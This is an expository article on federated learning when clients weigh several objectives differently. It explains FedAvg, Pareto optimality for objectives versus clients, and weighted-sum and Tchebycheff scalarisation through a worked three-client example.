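# Aggregating conflicting objectives across distributed learners: Pareto trade-offs and social choice

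## One shared model and participants who weigh objectives differently

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with whoever holds them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed model to a central server, which merges the copies it receives. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes medical records as a classic case, because the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems and are hard to combine.

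In "cross-device" federations, the clients are phones, wearables and similar gadgets, potentially millions of them with little data each. In "cross-silo" federations, they are organisations such as hospitals and banks, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) estimates that there are between two and a hundred of them. The best-known systems in use are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). Forty hospitals could in principle negotiate what their model should do, but a million phone owners can't, so a cross-device system needs a formula to combine their objectives.

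When a model's objectives conflict and the clients weigh them differently, someone has to decide which compromise the shared model learns, or whether to train more than one model.

### Federated averaging

The name "federated learning" and its basic algorithm come from a group at Google: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called the algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg. Ten years later it remains the de facto way to combine updates, according to *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026). One round goes like this:

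1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current model parameters to them.
2. Each of those clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes, using stochastic gradient descent: on a small batch of examples it computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats.
3. Each client returns its changed parameters. The data stay put.
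4. The server averages the returned parameters, number by number. Client k gets the weight n_k/n, where n_k counts the training examples on client k and n counts all of them. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks sounds like a strange thing to do, and the justification is easiest to see when each client takes exactly one step on all its data. Averaging the resulting models then gives the same result as averaging the clients' gradients and taking one step with the average. That is ordinary gradient descent on

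f(θ) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and F_k is the average loss on client k's data. FedAvg lets each client take many steps between averages, because communication is the expensive part: phones are often offline, and they join in only while charging on an unmetered connection. The extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

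With many local steps, the exact equivalence no longer holds, and in general the average of two good networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was poor when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The broadcast at the start of every round therefore matters because it gives all the copies the same starting parameters.

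Updates can expose private information even when the data stays with the client. According to the same paper, a client's gradient in some simple text models reveals exactly which words its user typed.

Weighting each client by n_k/n, its share of all examples, is right if the aim is to do well on the average example in a hypothetical pool of everyone's data. It also gives a client with ten times the examples ten times the influence on the model. This is good sampling as long as the clients agree on what a good model is, but when they disagree, it amounts to giving them votes in proportion to how much data they have.

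### Different data, different objectives, different weights

Most research on disagreement between clients concerns data heterogeneity, where clients pursue the same goal on different data. For example, everyone wants a keyboard that predicts the next word, but people write different messages. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains that the local loss functions can differ so much that the clients' copies of the model move toward entirely different minima. This problem is usually called client drift, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues found that it reduces FedAvg's accuracy considerably, and more so as the data grow less alike. This disagreement would disappear if every client had a large random sample of everybody's messages.

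Clients may also have different sets of objectives (objective heterogeneity). In *FedCARE*, Tripathy, Bera and colleagues (2026) describe a federation of hospitals in which a large intensive-care unit cares most about identifying patients at high risk of death, a hospital short of beds wants accurate estimates of length of stay, and another wants to reduce readmissions. In *Federated Multi-Objective Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) record these differences in a grid, with a one where a client has an objective and a zero where it does not.

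A grid of ones and zeros cannot express the position of someone who cares about both speed and energy, but mostly about speed. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, named this situation preference heterogeneity: the clients share the same objectives and give them different weights. One of their illustrations is a fleet of drones learning to plan trajectories. Flying fast uses energy, and each drone has its own weights on speed and on saving energy. Formally, client i has non-negative preference weights w_i1, …, w_im on the m objectives f_1, …, f_m, and it trains on the weighted sum

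f^i(θ) = w_i1 f_1(θ) + … + w_im f_m(θ).

Their other illustration is a submarine that should travel as short a distance as possible and bring up as much treasure as possible, measured by value, but the valuable treasure lies deep. A client that puts nearly all the weight on distance should learn to take the nearest chest, while one that puts nearly all the weight on treasure should learn to dive to the bottom. A federation that trains a single model may teach both submarines to go for a chest halfway down. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this outcome might not look bad in the results, because the two clients could get comparable scores on their own weighted sums. But the users who set the weights no longer control what the model learns. Hartmann and colleagues' algorithm, FedPref, therefore trains a separate model for each client.

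Different sets of objectives are a limiting case of different weights, since a client without an objective can give it a weight of zero. Data heterogeneity does not reduce to different weights. Two drone operators with identical flight logs would still choose different trajectories if one were in a hurry, and more data would not change that. Real federations can have all three differences at once.

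### A table of clients by objectives

The problem can be written as a table with one row per client and one column per objective, plus a set of preference weights. Each cell L_ij(θ) is the loss of the shared model θ on objective j, measured on client i's data.

| Client | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Preference weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₁₁(θ) | L₁₂(θ) | w₁₁, w₁₂ |
| 2 | L₂₁(θ) | L₂₂(θ) | w₂₁, w₂₂ |
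| 3 | L₃₁(θ) | L₃₂(θ) | w₃₁, w₃₂ |

Data heterogeneity makes the cells within a column differ. A missing objective leaves a cell blank. Preference heterogeneity appears only in the last column, so a server that monitors only losses will not detect it.

Gradient descent needs one direction, so training must reduce the table to a single number, or at least a single update. This takes two aggregations, one over the objectives inside each client and one over the clients. Economists face the same two choices when they build indices of a population's welfare from income, health and education. According to *Bayesian Inference for Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons* (2024), a disadvantage of these indices is that the analyst must choose one function to aggregate over individuals and another over attributes, along with somewhat arbitrary parameters such as the relative weights.

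Aggregating over objectives and aggregating over clients involve different decisions, so they should not be treated as one weighted sum. A client can decide for itself how much helpfulness to give up for a bit more harmlessness, but no client has the standing to decide alone how large a loss to one client is justified by another's gain.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) distinguishes conflicts within a client, whose gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness may point in opposite directions, from conflicts between clients. In its example, one client puts almost all its weight on the first objective, and the rest put almost all of theirs on the second. The first client's own update would bring its losses closer to the balance it asked for, but the averaged update can push them further away, and this risk grows with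 the other clients' total weight.

The order in which we aggregate over attributes and over people can change the result. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, consider a society of two people. Person 1 has a deprivation of 0.3 in health and 0.1 in education, and person 2 has 0.2 and 0.5. A row-first procedure scores each person, then combines the people's scores. A column-first procedure scores health and education for the whole society, then combines those scores. If we take plain averages throughout, both procedures give 0.275. If we still average over attributes but take the maximum over people, the results differ. The row-first procedure gives the two people scores of 0.2 and 0.35, so the society's score is 0.35. The column-first procedure gives 0.3 for health and 0.5 for education, so the society's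 score is 0.4. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, had already shown that the two orders always agree only under extremely stringent conditions.

Pattanaik and colleagues think the column-first order is seriously flawed, and their reason also applies to federations. Suppose that in one society, one person is fully deprived of both goods and the other of neither, while in a second society, each person is fully deprived of a different good. Each column contains a one and a zero in both societies, so a column-first rule that treats people alike within each column must rate the societies equally. Likewise, a server that receives only the average loss on each objective cannot distinguish a model that fails one hospital on every objective from a model that fails every hospital on some objective.

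Federated algorithms use both orders. The 2023 framework of Yang and colleagues is column-first. It averages each objective over the clients that have it, and the server then balances the averages. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025) use the row-first order for language models in *FIRM*. Each client merges its own objectives into one update, and FedAvg then averages these updates across clients. The researchers chose this order to limit network traffic. If every client sent a separate gradient for each of M objectives, the server would receive M times as much data per round, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

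When clients weigh the objectives differently, there is a more basic reason to start with the rows. If all clients had the same weights and every step were a plain sum, the order would make no difference. But each client's weights apply to its own row, so once the server has averaged the columns, it can no longer apply a weight of 0.9 for one client and 0.2 for another. The clients could send weighted losses or disclose their weights, but Hartmann and colleagues assume in *FedPref* that the weights stay private.

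### Two fields with nearly the same name

Many papers with "multi-objective" and "federated" in their titles have little to do with this problem. The survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) divides the work into two fields. In *multi-objective federated learning*, multi-objective methods help to run a federation. The learning task can be ordinary, and the conflict is between, say, the model's accuracy, the resources needed to train it and the leakage of private information. An engineer might search for settings that balance these well without changing the training procedure. In *federated multi-objective learning*, the task itself has several objectives, and the learning is federated because the data can't move. This second field is much smaller, and within it the survey uses the label "preference-driven" for the case where clients put their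 own weights on common objectives.

The drone example belongs to federated multi-objective learning. The two fields overlap, however, because some methods for running a federation treat each client's loss as a separate objective. Aggregating over clients then becomes a multi-objective problem even when every client has a single loss, so tools from one field appear in the other. Authors also use the labels inconsistently. Tripathy and colleagues write "multi-objective federated learning" for a task that the survey would classify as federated multi-objective learning.

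### Three clients and a model with one number

The smallest model that shows the difficulty has a single parameter, t, and two objectives, with losses t² and (1−t)². The first loss is zero at t = 0 and the second is zero at t = 1. Between those points, lowering one raises the other. Three clients share these loss functions and differ only in how they weight them. A1 and A2 put 0.9 on the first loss and 0.1 on the second, while B puts 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

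Take a client with weight w on the first loss. Its total loss is

w t² + (1−w)(1−t)² = t² − 2(1−w)t + (1−w).

Completing the square turns this into

(t − (1−w))² + w(1−w).

Only the squared term depends on t, and it is zero at the client's ideal, t = 1−w, which is 0.1 for A1 and A2 and 0.8 for B. The remaining term, w(1−w), is the lowest loss the client can reach, and it is above zero because the client's own two objectives conflict. It is 0.09 for A1 and A2 and 0.16 for B. A client's regret is its loss under the shared model minus its loss under the model best for its own weights. Here, that equals the squared distance between t and the client's ideal.

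| Client | Weights | Ideal t | Loss at its ideal | Regret at t = 0.1 | Regret at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0 |

If the three clients run FedAvg on their own weighted losses, local training moves each copy of t the same fraction of the way towards that client's ideal, so the shared model settles at the average of the ideals, weighted by data. With equal amounts of data, that average is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.33. If B holds ten times as many examples as each of A1 and A2, it is about 0.68. FedAvg was designed for clients who agree, and nobody chose either value, so the question of which t the three should share remains open.

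## Pareto optimality for objectives and for participants

We can rule out some values of t without deciding whose preferences count for more. In the example, both losses are higher at t = 2 than at t = 1, so no client has a reason to choose t = 2. Pareto optimality formalizes this kind of exclusion.

### Dominance, optimality and stationarity

Take several losses f_1, …, f_m that depend on the same model parameters θ. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) gives the standard definitions:

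- A model θ′ dominates θ if f_j(θ′) ≤ f_j(θ) for every j and f_j(θ′) < f_j(θ) for at least one j.
- A model is Pareto optimal if no model dominates it.
- A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower loss on every j at once.
- A model is Pareto stationary if there is no direction v in which all the losses fall, that is, no v with ∇f_j(θ)·v < 0 for every j.

The Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto set, and their lists of losses form the Pareto front. In the example, the set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the front is the curve of pairs (t², (1−t)²) from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

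A point can be weakly optimal without being Pareto optimal only if it ties with another point on at least one loss. If the second loss were the same at every t, no change in t could lower both losses. Every t would then be weakly optimal, but only t = 0 would be Pareto optimal.

An equivalent definition of stationarity is easier to compute. A model is Pareto stationary exactly when some non-negative weights λ_j, summing to one, make the gradients cancel: Σ_j λ_j ∇f_j(θ) = 0. The stationarity gap is the smallest length this weighted sum can have over all such weights, and it is zero at a stationary point. In the example, the gradients are 2t and −2(1−t). Weights λ and 1−λ cancel them at t = 1−λ, so every t from 0 to 1 is stationary. Outside that interval, both gradients have the same sign, so both losses can still fall.

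Every weakly Pareto-optimal model is stationary, but the converse depends on the shape of the losses. According to *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020), a stationary model is weakly Pareto optimal if all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and fully Pareto optimal if they are strictly convex (with no flat stretches).

Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity Pareto stationarity is a rather weak property. The weights λ can all be placed on one loss, so any point where one loss has zero gradient is Pareto stationary, regardless of the other losses. The point could even be a local maximum of that loss.

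### Why training aims only at stationarity

Yang and colleagues settle for stationarity in their federated framework because finding a Pareto-optimal model is NP-hard in general. With only one loss, a Pareto optimum is a global minimum, so the multi-objective problem is at least as hard as training a network to its global minimum. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) showed that deciding whether some weights bring a network's total error below a given threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is NP-hard, and most theorists expect it to lie outside NP. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) lists proofs that training is NP-hard even for a single artificial neuron with many inputs and for a two-layer network with only two inputs.

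These are worst-case results, and gradient descent often finds very good networks. But there is no known efficient way to confirm that a trained network is Pareto optimal, whereas a server can estimate the stationarity gap from gradients it already has. A paper's guarantee of a "Pareto" solution for a neural network is therefore usually a guarantee of stationarity. For smooth non-convex losses, Sampaio proves that shrinking the gap to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps in the worst case, so a gap ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps. The methods that reach stationary points look for a direction that improves all the losses together.

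### Optimal for the objectives or for the clients

The definitions apply to any list of losses, and in a federation that list can have one loss per objective or one per client. A model can be Pareto optimal for one list but not for the other. In *FedHV*, Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton (2026) call a problem task-wise when one shared model must balance several prediction tasks, and client-wise when the losses belong to clients or demographic groups. Yang and colleagues average each objective over the clients, so their guarantee is objective-wise. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, define Pareto optimality over the clients' losses.

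Under preference heterogeneity, client i's loss is a weighted sum of the objectives, f^i = Σ_j w_ij f_j. If every client puts positive weight on every objective, any point that is Pareto optimal for the clients is also Pareto optimal for the objectives.

To prove this, suppose that θ is not an objective-wise optimum. Then some θ′ has f_j(θ′) ≤ f_j(θ) for every j, with a strict inequality for some objective k. For each client i,

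f^i(θ) − f^i(θ′) = Σ_j w_ij (f_j(θ) − f_j(θ′)) ≥ w_ik (f_k(θ) − f_k(θ′)) > 0.

Every client is strictly better off with θ′, so θ is not a client-wise optimum either. The conclusion also holds under the weaker condition that each objective has a positive weight from at least one client. In that case, θ′ leaves no client worse off and makes at least one better off, so it dominates θ.

The converse fails in the running example. Every t from 0 to 1 is optimal for the objectives, but only the values from 0.1 to 0.8 are optimal for the clients. Below 0.1, a higher t brings all three closer to their ideals, and above 0.8, a lower one does. Compare t = 0.05 with t = 0.1:

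| | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on objective 1 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Loss on objective 2 | 0.9025 | 0.81 |
| Total loss of A1 and of A2 | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| Total loss of B | 0.7225 | 0.65 |

Moving to 0.1 worsens the first objective by 0.0075 and improves the second by 0.0925. Even A1 and A2, who weight the first nine times as heavily as the second, prefer the result. An algorithm that checks only the objectives has no basis for making this move.

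The interval from 0.1 to 0.8 is a simple case of a result Kuhn proved in 1967. When each loss is a distance to an ideal point, the Pareto set is the convex hull of those points, the smallest convex region that contains them. *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) gives another proof. With two parameters instead of one, three clients with different ideals would usually have a triangle of Pareto-optimal models.

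In general, the two kinds of optimality are related through what optimisation theorists call an ordering cone, the set of changes in the losses that count as making things worse. In ordinary Pareto dominance, a change belongs to the cone if some loss rises and none falls. When the clients judge, the cone also includes changes that improve one objective a little and damage another a lot, provided that no client thinks the exchange worthwhile. With a wider cone, more models are dominated and fewer are optimal. Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, state that if the cone comes from a matrix of weights, optimality under it is the same as ordinary Pareto optimality of the weighted losses, as long as the matrix has as many linearly independent rows as there are objectives. Here, each row holds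 one client's weights. The client-wise and objective-wise optima coincide if each objective has a client that puts all its weight on it. In the example, two such clients would have their ideals at 0 and 1.

All this depends on the clients sharing the same losses. When their data differ, the containment can be reversed. Suppose two clients share one objective, but their data give them losses of t² and (1−t)². Their average loss is lowest at t = 0.5, which is the only objective-wise optimum, while every t from 0 to 1 is client-wise optimal. So a client-wise optimum need not be optimal for the averaged objectives in a federation with both kinds of heterogeneity.

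### A preference cone in federated training

Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, argue that the objective-wise guarantee of Yang and colleagues does not ensure fairness between clients. Their algorithm, CR-FMOL, works on the clients' losses instead. In each round, a client trains on the sum of its own losses and sends the server its accumulated gradient Δ_i and its current losses. The server then chooses non-negative client weights λ_i, summing to one, that make the combined gradient Σ_i λ_i Δ_i as short as possible, and moves the model against that gradient.

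The cone limits this choice by keeping the vector of weights within an angle C of equal weights. An angle of zero gives a plain average. With ten clients in a round, equal weights are 0.1 each, a cone of 15° allows a single client at most about 0.18, and a cone of 30° allows about 0.27. The paper's derivation applies the cone to the clients' losses, but the algorithm as written applies it to the weights.

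The guarantee is one of client-wise stationarity, and it comes from using one gradient per client, although Rao and colleagues credit the cone with enforcing client-wise optimality. The model is client-wise stationary wherever a weighted sum of the clients' gradients is zero, and this holds for plain averaging too. The cone keeps training away from the ends of the front. In the running example, the combined gradient is zero at t = 0.1 + 0.7λ_B, where λ_B is B's weight. A 15° cone therefore lets training stop only between about 0.24 and 0.42, and a 30° cone only between about 0.14 and 0.52.

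The experiments provide no evidence that this helps. Rao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. All clients had the same task, so they differed in their data but not in their preferences. After 1,000 rounds, average accuracy was about 70% for FedAvg and about 50% for CR-FMOL. Accuracy also varied more across clients under CR-FMOL, with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points for a 30° cone and 25.4 for a 15° cone, compared with 24.6 for FedAvg.

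Rao and colleagues put the point at which CR-FMOL catches up in accuracy at round 1,550, but this is a forecast, since according to the acknowledgements no run went beyond 1,000 rounds. They give the promised gain for the worst-served client as "up to X%" and never fill in the number, and their closing claim that CR-FMOL beats FedAvg on efficiency, accuracy and fairness contradicts the reported figures. They do point out that the narrower cone gave the smaller spread, but narrowing the cone also makes the method more like plain averaging, and FedAvg had the smallest spread of all.

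### Why the criterion weakens as participants multiply

Even a perfect client-wise optimiser would rule out a smaller share of models as a federation gained clients. Suppose we compare two random models on M independent losses, one per client, with no ties. Each model is better on all M losses with probability 1/2^M, so one dominates the other with probability 1/2^(M−1). This is one half for two losses and 1 in 512 for ten.

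*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula and counts the Pareto optimal solutions in randomly generated test problems. Fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty. If twenty clients had interests as unrelated as those objectives, almost any model would be Pareto optimal. Real clients usually agree to some extent, which makes dominance more common. A1 and A2 agree completely, so removing one of them leaves the set of optimal values unchanged.

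A front for many clients is also too large to map. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and we want a set of models that includes, for each point on the front, a model at most e worse for any client. We can divide the range of every client's loss except the first's into 1/e slices, which makes (1/e)^(M−1) cells for M clients. In each cell that contains any models, we keep the one that is best for client 1. Every other model in the cell is no better for client 1 and at most e better for any other client, so the models we kept cover the front.

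Herzel, Bazgan and colleagues (2019), in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets*, prove a version of this in which e is a relative error, and they note that the order of magnitude cannot be reduced in the worst case. Guo and colleagues point out that for ten clients and an accuracy of 0.01, the count is 100⁹, or 10¹⁸ models. Ten models would be enough to serve ten clients, since placing one at each client's ideal would bring every regret to zero.

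The figure of 10¹⁸ applies to clients whose losses can vary independently, for example because their data differ. Far fewer models are needed when clients differ only in their preferences, because each client's loss is then a weighted average of the same m objectives. A collection of models that covers the objectives to accuracy e therefore covers every client to accuracy e. About (1/e)^(m−1) models are enough, however many clients there are. With two objectives and an accuracy of 0.01, about a hundred models are enough for a million clients.

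### What Pareto optimality leaves undecided

If a model is the only best one for some client, it is Pareto optimal however badly it performs for the others, because any other model would make that client worse off. In the example, B's ideal of 0.8 would remain Pareto optimal even if a thousand more clients with A1's weights joined. The two values that FedAvg reached under different splits of the data, 0.33 and 0.68, are also Pareto optimal.

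A Pareto-optimal model is also not always better than a dominated one. The model at 0.05 is dominated because all three clients prefer 0.1, but A1 and A2 would much rather have 0.05 than the Pareto-optimal 0.8, while B prefers 0.8. Total regret is 0.57 at 0.05 and 0.98 at 0.8. Dominance cannot decide between these two models. Choosing one requires a rule for weighing one client's loss against another's, such as a welfare function.

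## Scalarisation: turning several objectives into one

A scalarisation is a formula that combines several losses into one number for training to minimise. The most common one is the weighted sum, which the three clients in the running example already use. It takes non-negative weights λ_1, …, λ_m that add up to one, and training minimises

λ_1 f_1(θ) + … + λ_m f_m(θ).

If every weight is positive, a model that minimises this sum is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. If some weights are zero, the model is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, because lowering a loss with zero weight doesn't change the sum.

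### Averaging clients averages their weights

Suppose n clients share the same losses and the server minimises the plain average of their weighted sums. We can swap the order of summation:

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij f_j(θ) = Σ_j [(1/n) Σ_i w_ij] f_j(θ) = Σ_j w̄_j f_j(θ).

The average of the clients' weighted sums is therefore also a weighted sum, and its weights w̄_j are the clients' mean weights. In the running example, the mean weight on the first loss is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 2/3. A client with that weight has its ideal at t = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is where FedAvg settled when the clients had equal amounts of data.

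The shared optimum depends only on the mean of the clients' weights, so it is the same for a divided federation as for a united one with the same mean. Three clients who all put 2/3 on the first loss would also get t = 1/3, but each would have zero regret, whereas A1 and A2 have regrets of 0.054 there and B has 0.218. Harsanyi's theorem, from welfare economics, gives conditions under which a group should nevertheless use a weighted sum.

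Client weights can be replaced by their mean only if the clients share the same losses. If client i has its own loss f_ij on objective j, the average of w_ij f_ij over the clients equals the mean weight times the mean loss, plus the covariance between weights and losses. The covariance is positive if the clients who give an objective the most weight also tend to have the highest losses on it. Training can then reduce the average by lowering those clients' losses in particular, an effect that the mean weights don't capture.

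### Models that no weights select

Suppose a drone fleet must choose between three trained models, each with one loss for slowness and one for energy use. The fast model has losses (0, 1), the frugal model (1, 0) and the middling model (0.6, 0.6). All three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on slowness and 1−w on energy use, their weighted sums are 1−w, w and 0.6. The smaller of w and 1−w is never above 0.5, so the middling model never has the lowest sum, whatever the weights.

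All pairs of losses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards lower losses until it touches the last achievable point. The middling model lies on the higher-loss side of the segment that joins the other two, so the line reaches one of them last, whatever the weights. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that a weighted sum misses every solution on the non-convex parts of a front. The front in the running example is convex, so some weight leads to each t from 0 to 1, but a neural network's front is not guaranteed to be convex.

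We can also toss a coin to choose between the fast model and the frugal one. The expected losses are then (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the middling model on both objectives. The same is true of any lottery that picks the fast model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If only expected losses matter, we therefore lose nothing when the weighted sum leaves out the middling model.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions to earn rewards. If policies can randomise, the achievable expected values form a convex shape with flat sides, and maximising weighted sums with positive weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if policies must be deterministic.

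A lottery can be worse than a single model, though. In the running example, a coin toss between t = 0 and t = 1 also gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), while the single model t = 0.5 has losses of (0.25, 0.25). Averaging the parameters works there because both losses are convex. With neural networks, the averaged model may be useless, but the lottery still achieves its expected losses.

### When a lottery is acceptable

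Whether choosing a model by coin toss works well depends on how often the coin is tossed and whether losses average out. A fleet that makes thousands of flights can toss a coin before each one, and its average losses will be close to 0.5. If the server tosses once and deploys the winner, the expected loss is still 0.5 before the toss, but every client then gets a model that does as badly as possible on one objective.

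Some losses don't average out. If a drone's battery can't cover the fast route, using less energy on the previous day's flight doesn't help. A hospital may also object to giving different recommendations to two patients with identical records, and an auditor may want the same input to produce the same output every time. In such cases, the middling model is the only compromise available, and the weighted sum can't find it.

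Even where a lottery is acceptable, the weights give poor control over it. The lotteries between the fast and the frugal model form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so any weight on slowness above 0.5 selects the fast model outright, any weight below 0.5 selects the frugal one, and at exactly 0.5 all the lotteries tie. A client that changed its weight from 0.51 to 0.49 would switch entirely from the fast model to the frugal one. Qiu and colleagues use an example like this to argue for a different formula.

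### The Tchebycheff formula and its smooth version

Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max_j λ_j (f_j(θ) − z_j).

Here, z_j is the ideal value of loss j, the lowest value any model could reach on that loss alone, or slightly less. In the drone example the ideals are zero. With equal weights, the fast and frugal models both score 0.5 and the middling model wins with 0.3. It wins for any weight between 0.375 and 0.625. If lotteries are allowed and slowness has weight w, the winning lottery uses the frugal model with probability 1−w, so small changes in the weight have small effects.

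The drawback is a weaker guarantee. According to Lin and colleagues, a model is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the Tchebycheff formula for some weights. It is certain to be fully Pareto optimal only if it is the unique minimiser. When models tie, some may be dominated, because the maximum depends only on the largest term. With equal weights of 0.5, losses of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) both score 0.25, although the second pair dominates the first.

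The maximum also has kinks where the largest term changes, and gradient descent tends to zigzag across them. Lin and colleagues therefore replace it with a log-sum-exp:

μ log Σ_j exp(λ_j (f_j(θ) − z_j)/μ).

The smoothing parameter μ is positive, and the result exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m, which is 0.069 for two objectives and μ = 0.1. Every loss with a positive weight now affects the result, so (0.5, 0.2) scores better than (0.5, 0.5). For convex losses, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

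| Formula | When a minimiser is certain to be Pareto optimal | Which Pareto-optimal models it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All weights positive, or unique minimiser | Only those on convex parts of the front |
| Tchebycheff | Unique minimiser | All |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | All weights positive, or unique minimiser | All, under mild conditions, if μ is small enough; with any μ if the front is convex |

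In every other case, a minimiser is still weakly Pareto optimal. These guarantees apply only to global minima, but for a neural network, gradient descent guarantees only Pareto stationarity, whichever formula it uses.

Smoothing made a large difference in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which were not federated. One network learned three tasks on photographs of rooms: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces. Compared with a separate network for each task, equal weights improved the average result by 0.9%, plain Tchebycheff worsened it by 5.7%, and the smooth version improved it by 8.5%. On a set of eleven molecular properties, all the methods did worse than separate networks, but the average result was 58% worse with the smooth version, compared with 146% worse with equal weights and 252% worse with plain Tchebycheff. All these runs used uniform preferences,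 so they show that the smooth formula trains well but not that it follows a client's weights.

### What a weight of 0.9 means

A1 and A2 put 0.9 on the first loss, and the weighted sum gives them t = 0.1. Under Tchebycheff, with ideals of zero, the optimum lies where the two weighted losses are equal:

0.9 t² = 0.1 (1−t)², so 3t = 1−t, and t = 0.25.

| Weight on the first loss | Best t under the weighted sum | Best t under Tchebycheff |
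|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (A1 and A2) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 (the mean) | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 (B) | 0.80 | 0.67 |

In a weighted sum, the weights act as an exchange rate. A client with weights 0.9 and 0.1 will accept up to nine more units of the second loss to remove one unit of the first, and the trade-off along the front equals that rate at t = 0.1. Tchebycheff weights instead fix the ratio of the losses. With the same weights, the solution is t = 0.25, where the second loss is 0.5625, nine times the first. If a form asks clients to rate an objective's importance from 0 to 1, their answers could mean either an exchange rate or a ratio of losses.

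With μ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, the smooth version gives yet another answer, t ≈ 0.155. The result approaches the Tchebycheff value as μ shrinks and the weighted sum's value as μ grows. An engineer who adjusts μ to speed up training therefore also changes how the clients' weights affect the result.

Under Tchebycheff scalarisation, replacing the clients' weights with their mean changes the result. The server gets t ≈ 0.31 if it minimises the average of the three clients' Tchebycheff scores, but 0.41 if it averages the weights first and then applies the formula.

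### Limits, target ratios and units

Some clients would rather set a limit than a weight. They might want the fastest flights that stay within an energy budget, for example. Training then minimises one loss subject to limits on the others. In the running example, if the second loss must be at most 0.25, the first is lowest at t = 0.5. Limits can also reach non-convex parts of a front. Among the three drone models, the fastest with an energy loss of at most 0.7 is the middling one. But limits from different clients may be impossible to satisfy together. If A1 requires a first loss of at most 0.04, t can't exceed 0.2, and if B requires a second loss of at most 0.09, t must be at least 0.7.

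Users can also specify a ratio between the losses. In FedCMOO-Pref, an algorithm from *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (Askin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), they give a number r_j for each objective, and the algorithm looks for a model at which all the products r_j f_j are equal. In the running example, numbers of 0.9 and 0.1 give t = 0.25, as Tchebycheff does. While the products are far apart, the server chooses each update to bring them closer. Once they are nearly equal, it concentrates on lowering the losses.

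Askin and colleagues tested this on images that each contained two handwritten digits. The final losses matched moderate ratios well but not lopsided ones. When one task was harder than the other, the easy task ended up with a lower loss than the ratio specified. The algorithm also uses a single set of ratios for the whole federation, so clients who disagree must agree on one before training starts.

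All these weights and ratios depend on the units of the losses. Switching the second loss to units a tenth the size, as from centimetres to millimetres, multiplies its values by ten. The Pareto-optimal models stay the same, and limits have the same effect if we convert them too. But A1's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 now give t = 0.53 instead of 0.1 under the weighted sum, and 0.51 instead of 0.25 under Tchebycheff, although A1's preferences have not changed.

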